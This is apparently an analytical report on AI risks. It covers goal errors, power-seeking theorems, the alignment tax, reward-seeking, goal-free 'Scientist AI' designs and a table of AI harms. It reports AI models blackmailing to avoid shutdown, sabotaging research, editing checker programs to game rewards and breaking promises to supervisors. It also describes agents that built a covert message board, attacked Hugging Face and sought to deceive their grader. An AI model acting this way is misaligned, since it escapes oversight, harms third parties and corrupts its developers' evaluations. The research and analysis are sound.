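Multiplying the chance of a harmful goal by an agent's capability assumes that damage grows in proportion to capability. Damage could grow faster if, for example, the agent becomes able to copy itself to computers its developer can't reach, or more slowly if the people and programs watching it also improve. The chance of a harmful goal may change too, since a more capable agent understands instructions better and should make fewer mistakes. If capability and damage both doubled while the chance fell from 1% to 0.7%, expected harm would still rise by 40%, but a fall to 0.4% would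 reduce expected harm by 20%. Researchers will largely have to find out by experiment whether better training can reduce goal errors, and whether those errors become more or less common as agents become more capable.

### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the two premises of the argument for existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that AI will become so much more intelligent than people that they lose control of it. Müller and Cannon think this requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. An agent with general intelligence might abandon a foolish goal, and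 one with only instrumental intelligence might be unable to outwit humanity.

One reply is that an agent can think about a goal without giving it up, just as a burglar can follow an argument against theft and still steal. Bostrom anticipated part of the objection, writing that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be excellent at planning and lack whatever it needs to understand them. An agent would also presumably judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, which would usually give it reason to keep them.

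Another reply is that instrumental intelligence may be dangerous enough on its own. An agent could be better than people at breaking into computers, persuading people and designing weapons without ever questioning the goal it uses these skills to reach. These replies show that both premises can be true of the same agent, but not how often an agent that can reflect on a harmful goal would keep it. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore still counts against treating the danger as inevitable.

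### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and co-authors tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always chooses the actions that earn the most reward in the long run. They define a state's power as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how much reward the agent could earn from there. A state that keeps more options open generally has more power.

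A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and later choose among three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state the agent can reach only by staying on. An agent that maximizes the reward of its final state will therefore avoid shutdown under three-quarters of the assignments. With *n* final states that require staying on, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

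The result depends on weighting all assignments of rewards equally, but developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. It also depends on how one counts outcomes. The share in the example falls from three-quarters to half if the world can turn out in three different ways after a shutdown and the agent cares which one occurs.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption of random goals and finds that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open later. He does not find a similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* raises further problems. One is that an agent can want to keep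 its options open without wanting to take away anyone else's. To threaten humanity, it would have to seek a great deal of power at other people's expense.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the theorems to agents that choose imperfectly, which answers one common complaint. But the extended theorems still rely on counting possible goals, and in practice it matters which goals training tends to produce. The theorems make a tendency to avoid shutdown unsurprising, but they give little idea of how strong it would be in a real agent.

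### Whether training can produce the right goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case about training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI model until it behaves well rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having surviving children. People came to want sex and sweet food, and once they had the technology they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI model could likewise acquire goals that produce good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has more options. If it is by then more capable than its developers, it can stop them from correcting the mistake, so they have to get its goals right on the first attempt.

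In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue the opposite, that the way developers train models makes AI easy to control. Evolution could shape the brain only indirectly, through genes, whereas developers can change any connection in a model directly. They can also run the same model through thousands of invented situations, erase its memory and start again. No parent or government has had such control over a person. Belrose and Pope also expect models to learn ordinary human values fairly early, because so much human writing expresses them.

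The two sides disagree mainly about whether mistakes will show up while people can still fix them. If they do, developers can use each generation of models to improve their methods before the next. If a model can hide the mistake, or if the mistake makes no difference until the model is very capable, successes with weaker models may be little evidence that the same methods will work on stronger ones. Recent experiments give some evidence for each view.

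### Correcting behaviour through training

In tests published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not cover agents acting on their own. In unfamiliar situations, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rebellious machines. The models behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

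The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The average rate was 22% at first. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered it only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more examples lowered it to about 1%.

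A much smaller set of examples, only 3 million tokens, in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. These examples hardly resembled the test, so the model probably didn't improve just by practising for it. It also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

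On the first test, a fall from 22% to 1% implies that φ was at most about 5%, if the model lost no ability. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, so 3 million more would be unlikely to reduce ability much, although we can't rule that out from the misalignment rates alone. However, the situations were invented and the models were fairly old. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models from the leading developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so better training had not eliminated such failures.

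Another method separates bad behaviour from good inside the model. It deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. This is a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers can use a monitor to detect and penalise cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

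In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead add two small sets of artificial neurons to the model. When the monitor detects cheating, training changes only the first set. Otherwise, it changes both. The cheating habit therefore collects in the first set, which the developers delete before using the model. This is much like the removable virology module that Roland and colleagues tested, except that the deleted part holds a habit rather than knowledge of a subject.

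In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. It also returned the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by changing that program. The monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating. Penalizing detected cheating stopped that form, but the model cheated in another way about 26% of the time. With the removable neurons, it cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted those neurons, and almost never afterwards. The share of problems it solved was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training, which matched the best alternative methods.

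That is a nearly complete separation, with no measured loss in performance. But replacing a test is quite different from solving a problem, so there was a distinct behavior to remove. A habit that helps on some tasks and does harm on others would be harder to isolate.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Early measurements were encouraging. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Teaching the model to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The model got worse at some reading and translation tests, but mixing ordinary text into the later training recovered most of the loss. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those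 of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse at standard language tests but larger ones better at some of them. The loss in performance thus seemed to shrink, and even become a gain, as models grew.

One reason is that customers usually want an aligned model. A model that ignores instructions is less useful as well as risky, so correcting it also improves the product. Making an opioid less addictive, by contrast, doesn't improve its pain relief. However, these early figures come from chatbots that answered questions, and they don't measure the cost of making an agent stop when it could finish a job by breaking a rule.

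### Models that learn to please the grader

The reinforcement learning that has done much to make agents capable may also teach them the wrong goal. A model could learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both behaviors get the same score as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader likes a certain feature, *f*, and users dislike it. The other learns the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy produces the feature, the measure is

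R(grader likes f, users dislike it) − R(grader dislikes f, users like it).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The feature can be trivial, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers trained models to each please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

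They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its capability training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but finishing the job meant using it. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as the model became more capable.

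Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose, while choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. This suggests the model had not simply become more easily swayed by documents. But the rise was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

A related line of work tries to explain such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads. In its simplest form, where training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward,

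change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the others. The covariance between trait and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives a rise of 0.1 in the trait's share, from 50% to 60%, even if the trait plays no part in the grading. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this effect in a small simulation, where a trait that merely tended to accompany good answers became more common and one that tended to accompany bad answers became rarer.

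More varied training may also make a model more likely to seek reward. A model trained on one kind of task can do well by learning a trick for that task. If it trains on a thousand kinds, it practises each trick on only a thousandth of the tasks, but on every task it can practise working out what the grader will reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts this effect, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computation. If these predictions are right, developers will find it hard to separate reward-seeking from capability, because varied training also makes a model good at many kinds of work.

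However, trying to do what the developer intended also works on every task, provided the grader rewards it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes, so better graders should reduce it. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed, so that it does not learn to cheat against instructions. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that with such techniques it is far from certain that these motives will arise. The group's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that AIs with these motives would at first be easier to defend against than an AI with long-term plans of its own, but would pose an enormous risk if they were far more capable than people.

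### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, the test of 898 known software flaws on which Claude Mythos Preview had done well. An agent had to exploit a given flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the flaws cannot be exploited. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (about 22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident.

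OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. It had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so some details may be wrong.

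Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would also read their records to check how they had obtained it, so they began looking for ways to deceive the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in this.

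Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. This bears on Müller and Cannon's objection because the agents could consider whether they were doing the right thing, and most carried on.

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Extra effort may solve a task that has a solution, but an agent that keeps trying an impossible task will eventually run out of permitted methods. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, although that share also depends on how many agents of each kind the company had launched.

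Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website gave no way to set the time. The agent found a way to take full control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI says that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. It also says that developers often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a similar result in four small games, where models often learned to exploit built-in loopholes without being told to.

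Still, useful and harmful persistence do not seem to be exactly the same trait. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving access. So agents could keep working on a task while ruling out a particular step.

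OpenAI's later experiments support the same conclusion. The company repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in Codex, its coding product. In preliminary tests, the rate at which agents broke into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The model was unchanged, so at least some of the danger came from how OpenAI had set up the exercises.

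That hundredfold reduction is in break-ins, while the benefit is measured in solved tasks. To hold the benefit fixed, one would need to check that the agents still solved as many of the other 700 tasks. If they did, the harmful part of their persistence was almost entirely separable from the useful part. If they solved far fewer, the new instructions worked partly by making them give up sooner. The reason the instructions worked also matters, because a reward-seeking model might obey them because they suggest that the grader disapproves of break-ins, and might behave differently where it expects no grader.

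A developer could also reward an agent for stopping and reporting that a task looks impossible. The agent would then sometimes give up on tasks it could have solved with more effort, which would be an alignment tax. This loss should shrink as agents get better at telling hard tasks from impossible ones, so greater capability could make agents safer in this respect.

The agents' cooperation had a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they carried the habit over to the message board. Some even risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, so seeking reward for themselves explains only part of what happened. The agents had also learned to help each other, and they did this even when it meant helping others cheat.

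### Safety scores and general ability

If more capable models also scored better on safety tests, developers might hope that progress in AI would reduce goal error without separate work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one score, then calculated how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with it. Some correlated closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on other tests barely correlated with ability or worsened as it increased. For example, more capable models knew more of the hazardous biology in the WMDP test.

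Ren and colleagues worried that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They proposed that safety research concentrate on properties that can improve separately from general ability. That is a sensible way to choose research projects, but reductions in harm that come with greater general ability still count. The correlations can't show that greater ability caused the better scores, because companies with more capable models may also do more safety training.

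Those results are from 2024, and more capable models have since made safety scores harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can do well on a safety test by working out what the test rewards. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the grader and the users wanted different things, the model in one example treated this as a test and wrote the code users wanted. A high score may then reflect skill at recognising tests. Training can also improve a score without improving much else. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations like those in their test, it did better on the test but no better in separate audits.

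Højmark and colleagues use training to change what a model believes, which makes the test less obvious because nothing in the prompt mentions the conflict. But this method requires retraining the model, and for the leading closed models, usually only the developer and any outsiders it invites can do that.

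## Proposals for AI that does not pursue goals

Better training can make an agent less likely to pursue a harmful goal, but a developer could instead try to build a system that pursues no goals. If that system solved people's problems as well as an agent does, it would be a clean substitute, as wind power is for coal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, favours this approach. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he attributes incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to training models to imitate people, who have goals, and then rewarding the models for results.

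### Tools, services and narrow systems

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI". A tool would show the user its calculation and the alternatives, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Users would have to spend time reading the tool's advice and acting on it.

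A tool can still affect the world through its answers. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”?* describes a machine that has to eliminate a disease and chooses its report according to how it will affect the patient who reads it. A report frightening enough to kill the patient would count as a success because it would also eliminate the disease. A safe tool therefore has to find the answer first and then present it without choosing the wording to influence what people do.

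The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Instead of one general system with lasting goals, society would have many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each service could act within its task but would have no open-ended goals. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could eventually cover almost any task. Running a whole company this way would require coordinating hundreds of services, and a system that manages them well starts to resemble the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage in which Drexler says he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted.

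The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build systems with two of these, such as a self-driving car that drives well by itself but can't do anything else, or a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but leaves each decision to a person. Aguirre wants governments to enforce the limit by capping computing power and making developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three. People could still use specialized and advisory systems, but they couldn't buy one that does any job unsupervised.

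The best existing example of a clean substitute is probably AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but biologists can now download predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold lacks generality and autonomy, but biologists don't need either to get a protein's shape. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes DeepMind's use of AI on "root node" problems, which hold back much other research. However, AlphaFold had a precise question to answer and well over 100,000 known structures to learn from, and few problems have both.

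Narrow systems can also be misused. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and co-workers took a drug-design program that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward toxicity. The program had no goal beyond the score its users gave it, yet in under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

### How a Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the most detailed design for a general system without goals. They argue that an AI system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it). A system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

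The first part of the system, the world model, proposes theories to explain the data. It weights each theory *T* by

P(T | data) ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T).

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second favours short theories, with length measured in bits. A theory that is ten bits longer than another must score about 1,000 times higher on the first factor to get the same weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda takes extra bits.

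The second part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data).

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new drug equally well. One implies a 40% chance of liver damage and the other implies none, so the machine should estimate the risk at 20%. An ordinary neural network might rely on the second theory alone and confidently predict no risk. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average across them.

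Much of the data would be text, including many false statements. Galactica, a model Meta released in 2022, was trained on about 48 million scientific papers and other reference works, but it still invented facts and references. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that Meta withdrew the public demonstration soon after release. A Scientist AI would treat "this author wrote X" as an observed fact and estimate whether X is true. The author may have written X because it is true, by mistake, or to deceive. By accounting for these possibilities, the system could learn from an advertisement without learning to imitate it.

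Developers also have to avoid giving the system a goal by accident. If they rewarded it for accurate forecasts over many years, it could earn more reward by making the world more predictable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The system learns from a fixed set of past data, and its reward never depends on the effects of its answers. It also starts afresh with each question, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.

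Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts, as when a losing candidate's supporters see a poll and stay at home. A user can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

### The safety case and the evidence so far

A further check decides whether to release each answer. The system estimates the chance of some specified harm, *H*, if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

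log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold the developer sets. The use of log-odds has an odd effect. With α at 0.5, the rule blocks an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million, a difference of about 0.69. It releases one that raises a risk from 30% to 40%, a difference of 0.44. A developer would need a low α to stop large increases in risks that are already high, and the system would then withhold many answers that add almost nothing to a tiny risk.

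This check is only as good as the predictor behind it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They define *R* by grouping untrained, randomly initialized predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards harmful results, and *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors.

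One of their examples is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, over 100 risky turns with each. For this to happen, the predictor used as its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10^−20,000. They present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

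Whether *R* is small depends on how correlated the errors are. A predictor that has wrongly learned, say, that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. Such a broad mistake should increase its training error, which gives developers a chance to notice, but it makes the tiny figure a poor guide. In practice, researchers can't calculate *C* or *R* directly. They could show that *R* is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

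LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is building the Scientist AI. Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would check the actions of models such as Claude and Gemini.

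The published work is still mostly theoretical. An experiment listed by LawZero found that existing open-weight models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, but it didn't test a Scientist AI. The step that turns ordinary text into records of who claimed what has requirements but no finished algorithm yet. As of 2025, researchers had tested the methods for weighing theories only on short theories in single fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models. Nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as a model trained in the usual way.

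LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If the theory is right, this may be true for answering questions. The entangled share, φ, used above for other hazards, would then be close to zero for hidden goals in a system that only predicts. The claim doesn't cover customers who want an AI to do work for them rather than answer questions.

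### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent around it. A short program queries the predictor for the next step most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that step, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the ability to act that the predictor's developers left out. The predictor may even output a plan to do this. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when a user asks for the best plan with the available resources, the AI system may be the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

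An agent of this kind has a written goal that people can inspect, which is an advantage over today's agents. Its plans could still be dangerous because of instrumental convergence. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and propose that a second copy of the predictor check every question and action for harm. A company can enforce the check if the predictor stays on its own computers, but someone who has downloaded the predictor can leave the check out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that laws and treaties will also be necessary.

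Good predictors could also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that the first powerful agents will be able to use whatever planning tools people have built by then. If so, restricting agents while promoting tools would reduce the danger today but might increase it once the restrictions failed.

Removing goals does even less to stop people who intend harm. An honest predictor would answer a would-be poisoner as accurately as it would a pharmacist, and Bengio and colleagues list weapons and propaganda among the possible misuses. Their guardrail could block such questions, but like Anthropic's classifiers, it couldn't always distinguish a researcher's question from an attacker's. Removing goals therefore addresses the kind of harm in the Hugging Face attack, but not the harm from people misusing an AI's virology or hacking skills.

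### The demand for agents

People also have to choose the safer system. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that they won't, because agents are more intelligent and more valuable. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Unlike a tool that learns only from the data it is given, an agent can also learn from the results of its own actions and choose which data to collect or which calculation to try next. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, that AI companies are building agents because users want them.

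AlphaFold is a partial counterexample to Gwern's argument, since it became extremely good at its task by learning from a fixed dataset. The argument is stronger for work that takes many steps, and evidence from such work has increasingly supported it. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as animation, architecture and data analysis. On average, each had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent completes a project only if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

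A system without goals couldn't do much of this work alone. Making an animation involves building a scene, rendering it, noticing what looks wrong and fixing it, perhaps hundreds of times. A predictor could estimate how likely the client is to accept each version, but a program that kept changing the animation to raise that estimate would be an agent with client approval as its goal.

A freelancer using a predictor as a tool could still finish the projects, so a fairer comparison includes the cost of the freelancer's time. If a project takes 600 steps and a person needs a minute to check and carry out each one, the work would take ten hours and cost about $220 at the average rate in the index. The client would save almost two-thirds of the original price, compared with nearly all of it if an agent could do the job alone.

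By this estimate, producing the animation without the danger of an autonomous agent costs about $220 more, though that figure depends heavily on the guess of 600 steps. But each client can save that money by using an agent, and much of any harm would fall on other people, so tools will probably lose much of this market unless governments restrict agents or make their owners pay for the harm.

The index measures what agents can do. It doesn't measure what customers buy or compare an agent with a person using a tool. Even the best agent failed on nearly 59% of the projects, and clients still need a person for those. But that share is falling fast, so people would give up more and more by avoiding agents. How easily a tool can replace an agent probably also varies a lot by type of work. A surgeon who would check every recommendation anyway loses little by using a tool, while a company that wants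 its network watched for intruders all night loses a lot.

### Drug discovery with and without an agent

LawZero (2025) names drug discovery as one use for a Scientist AI. To find a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in a disease, chemists make a batch of molecules, test them, work out why some did better and design the next batch.

An agent could run this whole cycle. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. Agents can already do something similar in computing research. A system called The AI Scientist handles the whole process from idea to written paper, and one of its papers passed peer review for a workshop in 2025, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026).

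With Bengio's design, the Scientist AI would propose experiments and people would decide which to run. It would look for experiments that do most to settle which theory is right, measured by

information gain = H(result) − average H(result | theory),

where *H* here stands for uncertainty in bits, not for a harm. Suppose two theories about where a molecule attaches to the enzyme are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the second gives 10%, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. In another, the chances are 60% and 40%, and the gain is only 0.03 bits. The chemists should run the first experiment, and they can work this out without a system that wants the drug to succeed.

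If the agent's goal were to find a molecule that scores well in the test, it might find one that interferes with the measuring equipment, much as OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their grader. The Scientist AI has less reason to do this, though its experiment generator also learns from a score, which measures information gain. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information. They also accept that a narrow agent might safely operate the laboratory robots if it could do nothing else.

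The safer design need not be much slower. If each batch takes three days to make and test, an agent could finish 20 batches in 60 days. If people took an extra day to review each batch, the work would take 80 days. Developing a drug usually takes ten years or more, mostly because of animal tests and clinical trials, so the extra 20 days would add less than 1%. For most drugs, people could keep nearly all the benefit without giving a general agent control of the laboratory. During a fast-moving epidemic, when regulators shorten the trials, a 20-day delay could lead to many deaths, and the pressure to let an agent run the laboratory would be much greater.

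## Which AI harms are by-products

Biological weapons, hacking and uncontrolled agents are among the worst dangers of AI, but most people are more likely to encounter an invented fact or a cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and the effects of widespread use, such as job losses. Their 2026 report leaves out bias, privacy and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, covers the environment and human rights. The table below also includes these harms.

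*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes hazards that arise when a model fails at something people want from those that arise when it succeeds at something they don't want. Inventing a court case is a failure, and correcting it takes nothing useful away from lawyers. A convincing scam email belongs to the second group, because writing it takes a skill that honest customers pay for. The distinction is a good first guess at whether a harm is separable, but it doesn't fit every case. Carbon emissions, for example, don't depend on whether the model's answer was good.

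The last column of the table gives a judgement for each harm, with the level of confidence in brackets. The rows on hacking, biology and loss of control are based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Harm | Benefit with the same source | Best known way to separate them | What is lost | Judgement (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre emissions | Computing | Clean electricity | Some money | By-product (high) |
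| Data-centre water use | Cooling | Closed loops or air cooling | Money and some electricity | By-product (high) |
| Leaks of private data | Knowledge from text, personal help | Cleaning the training data, limiting what agents can send | A little accuracy and convenience | Mostly by-product (medium) |
| Biased output | Predictions from past data | Better data, checks on each group | Some accuracy, or one kind of fairness | Mostly by-product (medium) |
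| Fabricated statements | An answer to any question | Looking up sources, declining when unsure | Some correct guesses | Mostly by-product (medium) |
| Flattery | Responsiveness to users | Training on both pressure and evidence | Some warmth | Mostly by-product (medium) |
| Deepfakes | Realistic images and voices | Filtering training images, signed recordings, consent checks | Some lawful uses and anonymity | Partly entangled (medium) |
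| Persuasion | Teaching and explaining | Training for accuracy | Some persuasive force | Largely entangled (low) |
| Cyberattack | Coding | Vetted access, faster repairs | Time, and some harmless work | Skill entangled, much of the harm separable (medium) |
| Biological misuse | Virology and vaccine research | Filtering training data, vetted access | Help for some researchers | By-product for most users, entangled for virologists (medium) |
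| Job loss | Labour saved | None; redistribution can compensate | Not applicable | Entangled (high) |
| Concentration of power | Savings from scale and automation | Competition law, legal limits on power | Some of those savings | Partly entangled (low) |
| Loss of human control | Persistent, independent work | Better training, narrow permissions | Some autonomy | Partly entangled (low) |

### Emissions and water

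A data centre does the same calculations whether its electricity comes from coal or wind, so its emissions are an ordinary by-product. Avoiding them requires clean power around the clock, because the servers run all night. In sunny regions, as described earlier, solar power with batteries can already supply that at about the cost of coal.

The emissions could still become very large if nobody pays to remove them. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy. In one version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the other, it starts a new industrial revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%. Both versions assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to only about $43 in 2100. The table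 shows emissions in 2100, in billions of tonnes a year. The savings figures are what remains after adding up the others.

| Source | Modest AI | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Economy without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Faster economic growth | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Savings from using AI to cut emissions | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

AI adds 0.1 °C to warming in the first version and 0.8 °C in the second. Part of this comes mainly from economic growth rather than data centres, since any technology that makes people richer raises emissions while the economy still runs on fossil fuels.

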